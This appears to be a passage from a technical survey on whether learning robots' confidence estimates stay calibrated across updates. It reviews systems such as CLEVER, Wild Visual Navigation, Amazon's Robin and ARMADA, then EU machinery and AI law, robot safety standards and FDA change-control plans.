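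*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a failure detector that looks for erratic movements and uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. Its designers acknowledge that there may be other types of failure, and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

Updating a policy can make a failure detector less reliable because the update changes the internal features that the detector uses. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala et al., 2026) tested this on 434 recorded attempts by physical arms running four VLA models. A detector with fixed weights had an AUROC of 0.62 on the task it was trained for, but only 0.54, close to chance, on another task with another fine-tuned version of the policy. Because the task and the policy changed together, it is unclear how much of the decline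 came from the change of policy. The detector was also weak to begin with, since it had learned from only ten attempts.

Their solution keeps most of the detector fixed and refits its last layer after every attempt, using only whether the robot succeeded. The refit uses a Gaussian prior centred on the original layer and gradually gives older results less weight, somewhat like MESU's memory window. This raised the AUROC to 0.66 after the switch, compared with 0.61 for a detector the researchers completely reset at the right moment. In simulation, the refitted detector beat the fixed one on four of five test suites.

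The alarm threshold adapts separately, and only after successful attempts, because an alarm can be false only if the robot succeeds. With a target of 10% false alarms, the long-run rate must be within about two percentage points of the target after 1,000 successes. That limits how often the detector interrupts good attempts, but not how many failures it misses. Jadhav and colleagues use "calibration" for this false-alarm rate, not for agreement between a policy's confidence and its success rate.

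### The missing measurement

Two searches of arXiv found no study that tracks a VLA policy's calibration across successive updates. One covered papers since June 2025 on VLA calibration during repeated fine-tuning, and the other papers since January 2025 on failure detectors that become outdated when a policy changes. The searches could easily have missed a relevant paper, especially one that uses different terms.

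A first experiment could add one measurement to tests that researchers already run. NORA-Long produces token probabilities, and Liu, Li and colleagues tested it 50 times on every learned task after each round of training. For one suite, that is 40 combinations of task and policy version, or 2,000 attempts. If they also recorded the policy's confidence before its first movement in each attempt, they could compare it with the success rate for each combination. Fifty attempts would usually be enough to detect a 15-point gap between confidence and success rate on a single task, but not a 5-point gap.

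Success rates alone cannot fill this gap. In the language-model experiments by Shihab and colleagues, coverage fell much further than accuracy, and something similar could happen in a robot that still performs its old tasks well. Suppose an arm succeeds on 90% of attempts at a task both before and after an update, but its reported confidence rises from 90% to 97%. A test of forgetting would show no change, but if the arm is set to ask for help when its confidence is below 95%, it would stop asking.

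## Physical robots that learn during use

Researchers have run few trials of physical robots that learn during use, and in most they did not check the robot's confidence against its results. *CLEVER* (Lee, Birr and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full test. It combines Bayesian updating, a measured expected calibration error (ECE) and a humanoid robot, but it covers recognising objects, not choosing movements.

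### How CLEVER learns a new object

CLEVER names the objects in a camera image and asks a person about those it is unsure of. It works in a loop:

1. A large pretrained network, Segment Anything, divides the image into separate objects without naming them. Another pretrained network, DINOv2, turns each object into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. Neither network changes during use.
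2. For every kind of object it has learned, CLEVER has a small Bayesian network that estimates the probability that the image shows that object. It chooses the name with the highest probability.
3. An optional filter combines the probabilities from successive frames.
4. If the result is too uncertain, the robot asks for help. The person says what the object is and shows it from several sides.
5. An algorithm selects the most informative of the new images. It prefers images on which networks sampled from the posterior disagree, and avoids choosing many that would teach the same thing.
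6. CLEVER retrains only the small network for that object, in under a minute.

CLEVER's probabilities, unlike the package arm's, don't have to add up to 100%, so every network can assign an unknown object a low probability. However, choosing the highest of many separate estimates favours networks that happen to estimate too high, so overconfidence could grow as the robot learns more objects.

For each new frame, the filter adds the frame's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), to a running total and subtracts the starting log-odds. From a starting probability of 50%, three frames at 70% give 93%, and ten give 99.98%. These results are correct only if the frames are independent evidence. Ten frames of an apple lying still aren't independent, so the correct probability may still be close to 70%. Lee and colleagues show that the filter smooths out noisy estimates, but this doesn't establish that the smoothed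 values are calibrated.

CLEVER computes each small network's posterior with a Laplace approximation that keeps some of the correlations between weights in the same layer. For known kinds of object, the first prior comes from training on synthetic images. After that, each posterior becomes the next prior. Three multipliers set the weight of the prior, the weight of the new data and the overall scale of the precision. CLEVER chooses them by minimising a theoretical upper bound on the error on new data, so its uncertainty depends on these multipliers as well as on Bayes' rule.

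### CLEVER's measured calibration

Lee and colleagues compared three versions on images of ten household objects from the humanoid robot ARMAR-6. Each object appeared in nine recordings of increasing difficulty, for example with more deformation. After each recording, the system trained on 40 of the 250 images. The last column gives the number of questions needed to reach 85% precision, meaning 85% of the system's identifications were correct.

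| Version | ECE | Final precision | Correct decisions about asking | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not Bayesian, no prior | 0.177 | 81.7% | 80.1% | 4.3 |
| Only the prior's mean | 0.092 | 90.0% | 82.6% | 2.4 |
| Full prior | 0.060 | 93.3% | 88.7% | 1.5 |

The full version had about a third of the calibration error (ECE) of the non-Bayesian one and needed about a third as many questions. But the non-Bayesian version was also not trained on synthetic images. The middle version started from the weights that this training produced, without the uncertainty around them, and achieved 73% of the reduction in ECE. The remaining 0.032 is small for a comparison with five random seeds and could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that the whole system is better calibrated than a plain network, but weaker evidence that passing on the uncertainty caused the improvement.

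In a second trial, 13 people each brought an object of their choice, some of them transparent, jointed or soft. For each question CLEVER asked, the person recorded 80 images, and CLEVER trained on 32 of them. It needed two questions on average, was right about whether to ask 91% of the time, and took about 18 seconds to train. The average ECE was 5.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.75 points between users. All 13 people succeeded in teaching their object, but this result is less useful than the ECE, because success meant that CLEVER's confidence exceeded 85%, which an overconfident network would reach sooner.

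Neither trial shows whether a Bayesian prior can prevent forgetting, because CLEVER mostly prevents it by using a separate network for each object. Learning a banana cannot change the weights of the apple network. The prior has to preserve knowledge only within one object's network, for example when the robot knows a folded T-shirt and then learns an unfolded one. To test the prior, researchers would have to check whether the network still recognised the folded shirt, and compare the result with that of a network trained without the prior.

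Adding a separate network can also cause errors even if the existing networks don't change. If the apple network scores an apple at 88% and a new pear network scores it at 91%, the robot will label it a pear. CLEVER reduces this risk by using images from earlier demonstrations as negative examples, so it still depends on some stored data.

The clearest failure involved similar objects. Lee and colleagues found it difficult to get well-calibrated uncertainty when the system had learned an apple and was tested on a red pear. The fixed networks probably represent the two fruits in almost the same way, which is again the weakness of a Bayesian last layer. Such failures are worrying for a household robot, since two medicine bottles may differ only in a few words on the label.

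The demonstration on ARMAR-6 used an apple, a banana and a T-shirt. The robot asked for help through its speech interface, learned from the answers and then recognised the objects. This shows that the loop can run on a real humanoid, but the demonstration was too small to estimate an error rate. It also measured no safety outcome, such as how often the robot would have handled the wrong object.

### A controller that asks for demonstrations

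Before CLEVER, Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019) built a robot controller that requests demonstrations of movements when it is uncertain and then learns from them. *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* describes this controller, which differs from KnowNo, whose planner stays fixed.

The controller has to cope with hidden changes, such as a heavier limb. Its input is a short history of states, actions and rewards, because a heavier limb shows up only as a slower response to the same force. A mean-field Bayesian network samples several possible actions for each input. The robot carries out their average, and their standard deviation measures uncertainty. The controller stops and asks when

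recent average uncertainty > c × average uncertainty in conditions it has trained on,

where c sets how cautious it is.

Thakur and colleagues' rule makes the same decision even if the network's standard deviations are three times too small everywhere, because both sides of the comparison shrink equally. The same error can change the decision under the act-or-ask rule, which compares a probability with a fixed threshold. But Thakur and colleagues' rule fails if the standard deviations are too small only under unfamiliar conditions, as can happen with mean-field networks.

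The researchers tested the uncertainty on a physical pendulum, which a motor had to swing up and balance. They trained the controller with one weight on the pole and ran it five times with each of several weights. Runs with higher uncertainty generally earned less reward. This is evidence that the uncertainty ranks conditions by difficulty. However, the uncertainty is measured in units of motor torque, so it does not give a probability of success.

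The requests for demonstrations were tested only in simulation, with other trained controllers in place of human experts. In one test, the first two conditions were similar and the third was different. After two requests each, a learner that asked only when uncertain performed better across all the conditions than one that asked every time, because it had saved its second request for the third condition. When the conditions came in random order, it performed nearly as well as the learner that always asked, with fewer demonstrations. It retrained on all its old data after each request, so the tests did not show whether it could learn without forgetting.

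### Learning where to walk

An outdoor robot can get some of its training labels without asking anyone. In *Wild Visual Navigation*, Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024) taught four-legged ANYmal robots to recognise ground they could cross. While a person steers, the system compares the robot's speed with the commanded speed and labels the ground passable if the two are close. It then finds that patch in images taken before the robot reached it, and learns what passable ground looks like from a distance. All this runs on the robot, which starts using updated weights every five seconds.

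Ground that the robot has not walked on has no label. The system treats it as impassable, but gives this guess less weight if the ground resembles places where the robot has walked. To measure the resemblance, a small network learns to compress and reconstruct the visual features of walked-on ground. If L is the reconstruction error for a new patch, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the error on walked-on ground, then for L above μ

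confidence = exp(−(L − μ)² / (2k²σ²)).

The confidence depends on k, which engineers choose. For a patch whose error is three standard deviations above the mean, k = 2 gives a confidence of 32% and k = 3 gives 61%. The confidence therefore measures similarity on an adjustable scale. Mattamala and colleagues did not compare it with how often the robot could cross such ground.

In an Oxford park, the robot could barely tell ground from obstacles after 21 seconds of training, but after two minutes it could separate a dirt path from a tree. In a wood, after two minutes of steering, it reached 8 out of 8 goals on its own, including some behind trees. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 63%.

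The robot then followed a park footpath on three runs of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 km. On the second run, the researchers raised k from 2 to 3 and the accepted false-positive rate from 15% to 30%. The robot walked towards patches of mud that looked like the path, and a person had to correct its direction. Because both settings changed at once, the run cannot show which one caused the mistake, but it shows that less cautious settings can have physical consequences within a few hundred metres.

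For these long runs, Mattamala and colleagues trained the robot for less than two minutes and then switched learning off, so the results are for a recently trained model that no longer changes. The system stores the training data from the whole outing and samples from them at random, which is a form of replay. Its longest teaching session lasted seven minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about forgetting over weeks or months.

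### Predicting whether a pick will hold

Amazon's Robin arms provide far more field data. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates the probability that an arm will pick up a package and keep hold of it. The model averages estimates from five sets of decision trees, using measurements such as the package's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of suction cups that would touch it. The system ranks the possible picks, and the arm carries out the best one that would not cause a collision.

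In a comparison of two ways to rank packages, the fleet made about 1.16 million picks with each. Picks ranked by the package's position in the pile succeeded 92.3% of the time. Those ranked by predicted success succeeded 93.7% of the time, with 19% fewer failures. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet was by then handling up to 6 million packages a day and had handled more than 2 billion.

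These figures show that the model helps choose picks, but not that its probabilities are right. The researchers evaluated its predictions only by how well they ranked picks, with an AUROC of 0.76 for picks near the centre of a package and 0.85 for picks anywhere on it.

The predicted probabilities of success may be too low because the researchers deliberately included extra failures, which are rare, in the training data. About 15% of the training picks had failed, compared with 5.6% in one of the test sets. A model that learns the training mix will give odds of failure about three times too high, so it would predict about 86% for a pick that really succeeds 95% of the time. The ranking of picks would not change, but an arm that asked for help whenever its estimate was below 95% would ask far too often unless engineers corrected the estimates.

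Amazon would have had ample data to check the model's uncertainty estimates. If engineers gave a new version of the model 1% of 5 million daily picks, it would make 50,000 picks in a day. Split evenly among ten confidence levels, those picks would be enough to measure a success rate near 95% at any one level to within about 0.6 percentage points. The 2023 paper instead supports its favourable assessment of the estimates with "anecdotal studies".

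Retraining on recent outcomes seemed to help, though less clearly than the paper suggests. For picks near the centre, a model trained on newer data had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.725 for an older one, but the newer data set was 70% larger. For picks anywhere on the package, the older model did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.807 compared with 0.802 for the newer one. Adding off-centre picks to the training data helped more than using newer data.

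Some errors would remain however often Amazon retrained the model, because many failures came from faulty hardware, such as worn suction cups, that the model's inputs did not describe. The model will overestimate the chance of success for an arm with a worn cup until someone replaces the cup or adds a measurement that reveals the wear. Comparing predicted and actual success for each arm separately would help to find such faults, because a gap on just one arm suggests a fault in its hardware.

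*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) used learning to adjust the picks themselves, which reduced failures by 20% in more than 2 million picks in test cells. Adjusting picks also makes calibration harder, because a system that searches for the pick with the highest predicted success tends to find picks whose predicted success is too high.

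### Learning when people take over

Another group of robots learns from the moments when a person takes control. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which an operator watches the robot constantly and steers it whenever it seems about to fail. While the robot keeps working, its next version trains heavily on the operator's corrections and ignores the two seconds or so before each one, when the robot was probably making a mistake.

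On two physical tasks, inserting gears and packing coffee pods, the operator and robot together always succeeded. The robot's own success rate rose over three rounds of training and was 27% higher than with the best earlier method. These results come from 32 attempts per task with one operator, so a success rate near 80% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

Sirius uses no confidence estimate, since the operator decides when to step in. This arrangement is safe as long as the operator pays attention, but each intervention hides whether the robot would have succeeded alone, and a calibration test needs that outcome. If the operator interrupts 20 of 100 attempts and the other 80 succeed, the robot's unaided success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Only attempts without help would narrow that range.

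Later systems call a person only when an automatic monitor raises an alarm. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, which predicts the robot's next camera images. One detector checks whether the predicted images resemble those that preceded earlier human interventions, and another checks whether they are far from anything familiar. On ten physical tasks, the robots and their five operators together succeeded more than 95% of the time.

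Sirius-Fleet relaxes the test for unfamiliar situations on tasks where people intervene less. This reduces interruptions as the robot improves, but the intervention rate can also fall because operators have become tired or too trusting. The monitor would then call operators less often, which would lower the rate further and relax the test again. Occasional attempts under full supervision would show whether the robot had improved.

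*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares each attempt with successful human demonstrations and raises an alarm if the robot's internal features differ too much from all of them. The researchers tested it on a physical arm that poured marbles, hung up a mug, put a mango in a drawer and folded a towel. After each update, they used 30 attempts to set a new alarm threshold and 30 more to test it. This is a rare example of researchers adjusting a monitor to every new version of a robot's policy. Accuracy, measured as the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm, averaged nearly 95%.

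As the robot improves, an alarm becomes less likely to indicate a real failure, even if the detector still catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts.

| Robot's failure rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |

An operator who has learned to trust an early version's alarms would therefore find that most of a much better version's alarms are false, even though the detector is just as accurate. The detector is also harder to test on a better robot. If a version fails 10% of the time, 30 attempts contain about three failures, too few to tell whether the detector catches 95% of failures or 70%.

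### New systems in 2026

Companies have begun to sell robots that learn on site. According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), factory workers can show Reimagine Robotics' robots a task, watch them try it and correct them on the spot. Reimagine Robotics (2026) describes one customer whose robots tend 3D printers overnight, and a cell of three robots that takes apart used hard drives. In the hard-drive project, the time to develop and try out a new behaviour fell from about a day to ten minutes.

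That figure measures how quickly the robot learned, not how reliably it performs. Because teaching is so quick, testing becomes a larger share of the work. If one attempt takes a minute, 100 test attempts take ten times as long as teaching the behaviour did. Such a test is especially important for a robot that works overnight with nobody watching.

In other new projects, many robots share what they learn. *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre*, an October 2026 article from Le Fil Robotique, describes 96 physical robots that learn mainly from each other's successes. To check the robots' confidence, the researchers would also need records of the failures.

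NVIDIA has used AI coding agents to rewrite robots' control programs after physical trials, as reported in HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*. The robots sorted pins, cut zip ties and fitted graphics cards into computers, succeeding 99% of the time with up to eight attempts at each step. If the attempts were independent, a 44% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach that figure. They were not independent, because the system used each failure to adjust the next attempt. Still, a supervisor should not be 99% confident in a single attempt, which matters if a failed attempt can break the card.

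### Learning on the robot or in reviewed releases

The systems differ in how soon new learning affects the robot, and in what their developers measured.

| System | When new learning takes effect | Confidence compared with outcomes | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | On site, after each answer | Yes, for object names | None |
| Thakur and colleagues' controller | After each request, in simulation only | Ranking against reward | None |
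| Wild Visual Navigation | On the robot, within seconds | No | Major interventions marked on a map |
| Robin's pick predictor | After training on past picks and fleet tests | Ranking only | Failed picks |
| Sirius | In rounds | No confidence estimate | Share of time under human control |
| Sirius-Fleet | In rounds | Alarms against human interventions | Interventions |
| ARMADA | In rounds | Alarms against failures | Failures and interventions |

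A person who has just shown a robot a new object wants the robot to recognise it right away. Learning on the robot helps with this but leaves little time for testing. CLEVER could still run a quick test on stored images, since it trains on only 32 of each user's 80. Engineers would have to set test images aside at random before CLEVER selects its training images, because it favours the hardest images and leaves easier ones behind. Even then, test images taken in the same minute as the training images would not show how the network performs the next morning in different light.

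If 100 household robots learn separately, each ends up with a different network, and a calibration test on one provides little information about the others. A fleet that shares a single release can combine its results. Robin's engineers could compare methods on a small percentage of picks before choosing one for general use. But a fault they miss reaches every arm that receives the release, while a fault that one household robot learns stays in that robot.

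Reviewing each release doesn't protect a robot from changes between releases, such as a cup that wears out the day after an update. The review also may not cover calibration, as Robin's tests show. A compromise is to let a robot learn while someone supervises it and stop its learning before it works alone, as Mattamala and colleagues did on the footpath. Engineers could then test the robot between the two stages.

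None of the seven systems in the table has a count of accidents or near misses. Failed picks and interventions are useful substitutes, but they mix harmless events with dangerous ones. A dropped envelope counts as a failed pick, and an operator may take over only because the robot is slow. A proper count would need the events to be defined in advance, such as contact above a certain force, an emergency stop or entry into a forbidden area.

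If ARMADA's 720 attempts, over three stages and four tasks, included no dangerous events, that would rule out only rates above about 0.4%, or one in 240 attempts. A day of 5 million picks without a dangerous event would rule out rates above about 0.6 per million picks, provided that the arms recorded every event and ran the same version all day.

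## Laws and safety standards for machines that change after sale

European law limits what a machine that changes after sale may do and determines which changes need a new safety assessment. It does not require manufacturers to check whether a learning robot's confidence matches its results, but calibrated confidence could help them meet some of the law's requirements, mainly those on estimating risk and alerting supervisors.

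### Self-evolving safety functions

The Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) will be the main European safety law for robots from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive with no transition period (Gowling WLG, *UK Machinery Legislation*, 2026), although dealers may keep selling machines that lawfully reached the market before that date.

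The Regulation has a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A safety function removes or reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. For example, a network that detects people and applies a robot's brakes performs a safety function. Telling pouches from bags usually isn't a safety function, so a network that only does this would usually fall outside the category, even if its overconfidence led the robot to waste a lot of detergent.

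Manufacturers of most machines assess their own products, but for a self-evolving safety function they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The body can examine a sample of the design, check a single machine, or approve and audit the manufacturer's whole quality system. The reasons given for this requirement in the law's introductory recitals are the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

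The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the category includes networks that learn only before sale. Gowling WLG takes the term to cover any machine learning in a safety function. Cristal Standards (2025) agrees, arguing that a trained network's behaviour evolved during training. But a recital in the EUR-Lex text excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A network frozen before sale can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rules by hand, so the recital doesn't settle the question. A robot that retrains its safety function every night falls into the category on either reading.

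### What a robot may not learn

The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, from behaviour the machine is meant to develop, and must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

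The package arm's movement space might be the conveyor and the shelf behind it. A hard limit or fallback controller could keep the arm within that space regardless of its confidence, but would not stop it from putting the wrong product on the shelf.

Calibrated confidence is more relevant to other requirements. Manufacturers must estimate the probability of an injury as well as its severity. If a robot slows down only when its confidence that the path is clear falls below some threshold, the probability estimate depends on how often the path is clear when confidence is above that threshold. Where safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the technical documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities, limitations and testing. This description could include a calibration result for each task.

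The Regulation requires mobile robots that work without a driver to alert a remote supervisor, where relevant, to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. A robot that uses its own confidence to decide when to raise these alerts will send too few if it is overconfident. Self-evolving machines must also, where relevant, communicate to operators what they are going to do and why, but the Regulation doesn't require them to communicate how likely they are to succeed.

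The Regulation requires manufacturers to state the uncertainty of noise and vibration measurements, and to cover calibration in the instructions for pesticide sprayers. It has no similar requirement for a learned model's predictions.

Control systems must also be able to keep data on the safety-related decisions of self-evolving machines for a year, and a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Both records serve only to show compliance when an authority asks for them. A manufacturer that wants to track calibration should therefore plan a separate record of confidence and outcomes.

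### Planned updates and substantial modifications

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change after sale counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change at work takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again.

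If a warehouse owner retrains a robot arm to lift crates much heavier than its manufacturer planned for, and the arm now needs bolting to the floor to stop it tipping over, the change is probably a substantial modification. If retraining instead makes a network fail to detect people more often, and the remedy is to restore the network's old weights, the change may not meet the definition, because it requires no new guard or support. The machine still has to be safe, but the definition works better for mechanical changes than for a decline in a network's performance.

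According to the recitals, the original risk assessment should address software updates foreseen at the time of sale. A manufacturer can therefore plan for nightly learning, but must consider in advance what the learning might change.

Separate rules apply to new robots of the same design. If a notified body approved the design by examining a sample, the manufacturer must report any modification that may affect compliance and get additional approval. The certificate lasts at most five years. For a design that changes every week, approval of the quality system is probably more practical, because the notified body assesses how the manufacturer tests its products, and the manufacturer must tell it about intended changes to that system.

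### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals more directly with continued learning. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

The package arm could create a feedback loop if it labelled its own photographs and trained on every label it was at least 95% confident in. If the arm is calibrated, at most about 500 of 10,000 such labels will be wrong. If only 80% of the labels are right, the arm will train on 2,000 errors and may become more confident in the same mistakes. Checking a random sample of the labels against a person's answers before the next round of training would reveal the problem.

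Under Article 43, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. An unplanned change counts if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. This definition is broader than the one for machinery because the change needn't require a new guard.

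Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Neither article mentions calibration or the uncertainty of a prediction. A provider could report that a network is 95% accurate without disclosing that its predictions carry 99.9% confidence.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements and changed how they apply to robots. They now apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, but will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by the same date. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the relevant standards for the AI Act to show that they comply.

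The Commission has to carry over the substance of Articles 8 to 15, so the rule on feedback loops should eventually apply to machinery. It must also carry over the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It is not required to carry over Article 43, but part of that article's approach may still apply through the documentation rules, which cover planned changes. The Machinery Regulation already excludes planned changes from its definition of a substantial modification.

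Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the move for leaving machinery in a "two-year limbo". Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never applies the emergency brake, with no record to explain why. The concern is reasonable because the Machinery Regulation does not yet have the AI Act's detailed rules on data and quality management. But it already has rules on self-evolving systems, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply until August 2028 even to products that remain directly under that Act. Machinery will be less well regulated than those products mainly if the Commission issues its rules late or makes them weaker.

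Some home robots may come under different laws, because the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives. The AI Act could still apply directly to some of these robots.

### Robot safety standards

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation state what a machine must achieve, and technical standards give engineers more detailed ways to do so. ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell and the application around it. The 2025 edition made the requirements for safety functions more explicit, added cybersecurity, and incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work close to people. Public summaries of the revision don't list the calibration or uncertainty of learned models among its subjects.

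Robot standards usually express the reliability of a safety function as a performance level. At level d, a common requirement for robots, the average probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. Engineers calculate this probability from the failure rates of components, the circuit design and its self-checks. They control software faults through strict development procedures. A trained network can make a dangerous mistake with no broken component and no programming error, so the calculation doesn't cover the network's main weakness.

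Testing alone could hardly fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a network causes fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a manufacturer would need to run it for about three million hours without one. That would take one robot 342 years, or 1,000 robots running day and night about four months. The network would have to stay the same throughout, so a robot that learns every night could never complete the test.

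In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It discusses changes in the data after training and describes designs in which a simpler supervisor keeps an AI system within safe limits. Technical reports set no requirements, so this one cannot oblige anyone to measure calibration. The two bodies have also been developing a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

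Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. This advice could put some indirect pressure on manufacturers to test calibration. If a robot injured someone after relying on a confidence threshold, its manufacturer might have to explain why nobody had checked how often the robot was right when its confidence exceeded that threshold.

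### Approving changes in advance

The United States already approves some changes to medical devices before they happen. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If a later update follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for it. FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

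- **Description of modifications:** what the manufacturer intends to change, such as retraining a network on images from a new scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain and test the network, and release the update, including the results that the update must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks.

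A plan can cover both automatic and manual updates. Its main strength is that the manufacturer sets the pass mark before seeing the results, so the manufacturer can't lower it to suit a disappointing update. The plan can't cover changes that nobody anticipated, and a poor test makes the pass mark less useful.

The guidance doesn't require calibration, but a plan could include it. A similar plan for the package arm might allow new kinds of package if accuracy on old kinds didn't fall and, for every kind, at least 95% of predictions above the confidence threshold were right. The US has no comparable approval process for industrial robots, so a manufacturer there could adopt such a plan only voluntarily.

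### A warehouse robot updated overnight

Suppose a driverless truck moves pallets through a European warehouse after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. A camera network estimates the probability that the next aisle is clear of people. If the estimate is above 99.9%, the truck enters at 2 m/s. Otherwise, it enters at 1 m/s. A separate laser scanner stops the truck if anything comes too close. Because the network reduces the risk to people, it performs a safety function and needs an outside assessment.

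The manufacturer planned for nightly learning in its risk assessment. An update may change the network's weights, but not the cameras, the threshold, the speeds or the area where the truck may drive. One night, the network trains on the day's images. Before the new version controls the truck, the manufacturer's procedure repeats these tests.

| Test | Why repeat it | What a calibration check could add |
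|---|---|---|
| Stored images of people, pallets and empty aisles | Training may have weakened old abilities | Whether errors at high confidence have become more common |
| Processing time on the truck's own computer | A slower network reacts later | Nothing |
| Approaches to a moving dummy, in good and poor light | Camera, network and brakes must work together | Whether confidence matches results in physical trials |
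| Emergency stop, speed limits and laser scanner | Installing the update may have altered a setting | Nothing |

Testing on the stored images takes minutes. At one a minute, 100 physical approaches take less than two hours and are enough to find a large fault but not a rare one. The timing test matters because a delay of 0.1 seconds at 2 m/s lengthens the stopping distance by 20 cm, even if the network recognises everyone correctly.

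Suppose the old and new versions have the same overall accuracy on the stored images, 98.5%. Among 10,000 images that the old version rated at least 99.9% likely to be clear, eight showed a person, compared with 40 in 10,000 for the new version. A calibrated network should have at most about ten, so the update fails the calibration check even though it would pass an accuracy test. With the new version, the truck would enter occupied aisles at full speed five times as often, for the same number of aisles rated clear. The plan doesn't allow a different threshold, so the truck keeps the old version. Because calibration depends on the mix of cases, this check works only if the images contain people about as often as the real aisles do, or if the engineers correct for the difference.

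A good calibration result couldn't replace the scanner. Even 10,000 high-confidence images without an error would rule out only error rates above about 0.03%. At that rate, if the truck entered 500 aisles a day at high confidence, it could still enter an occupied aisle at full speed about once a week.

Calibration could not replace the legal assessment either. If the night's training had also taught the truck to use a loading bay outside its defined movement space, the manufacturer could not release the update under its plan, however well calibrated the network was.
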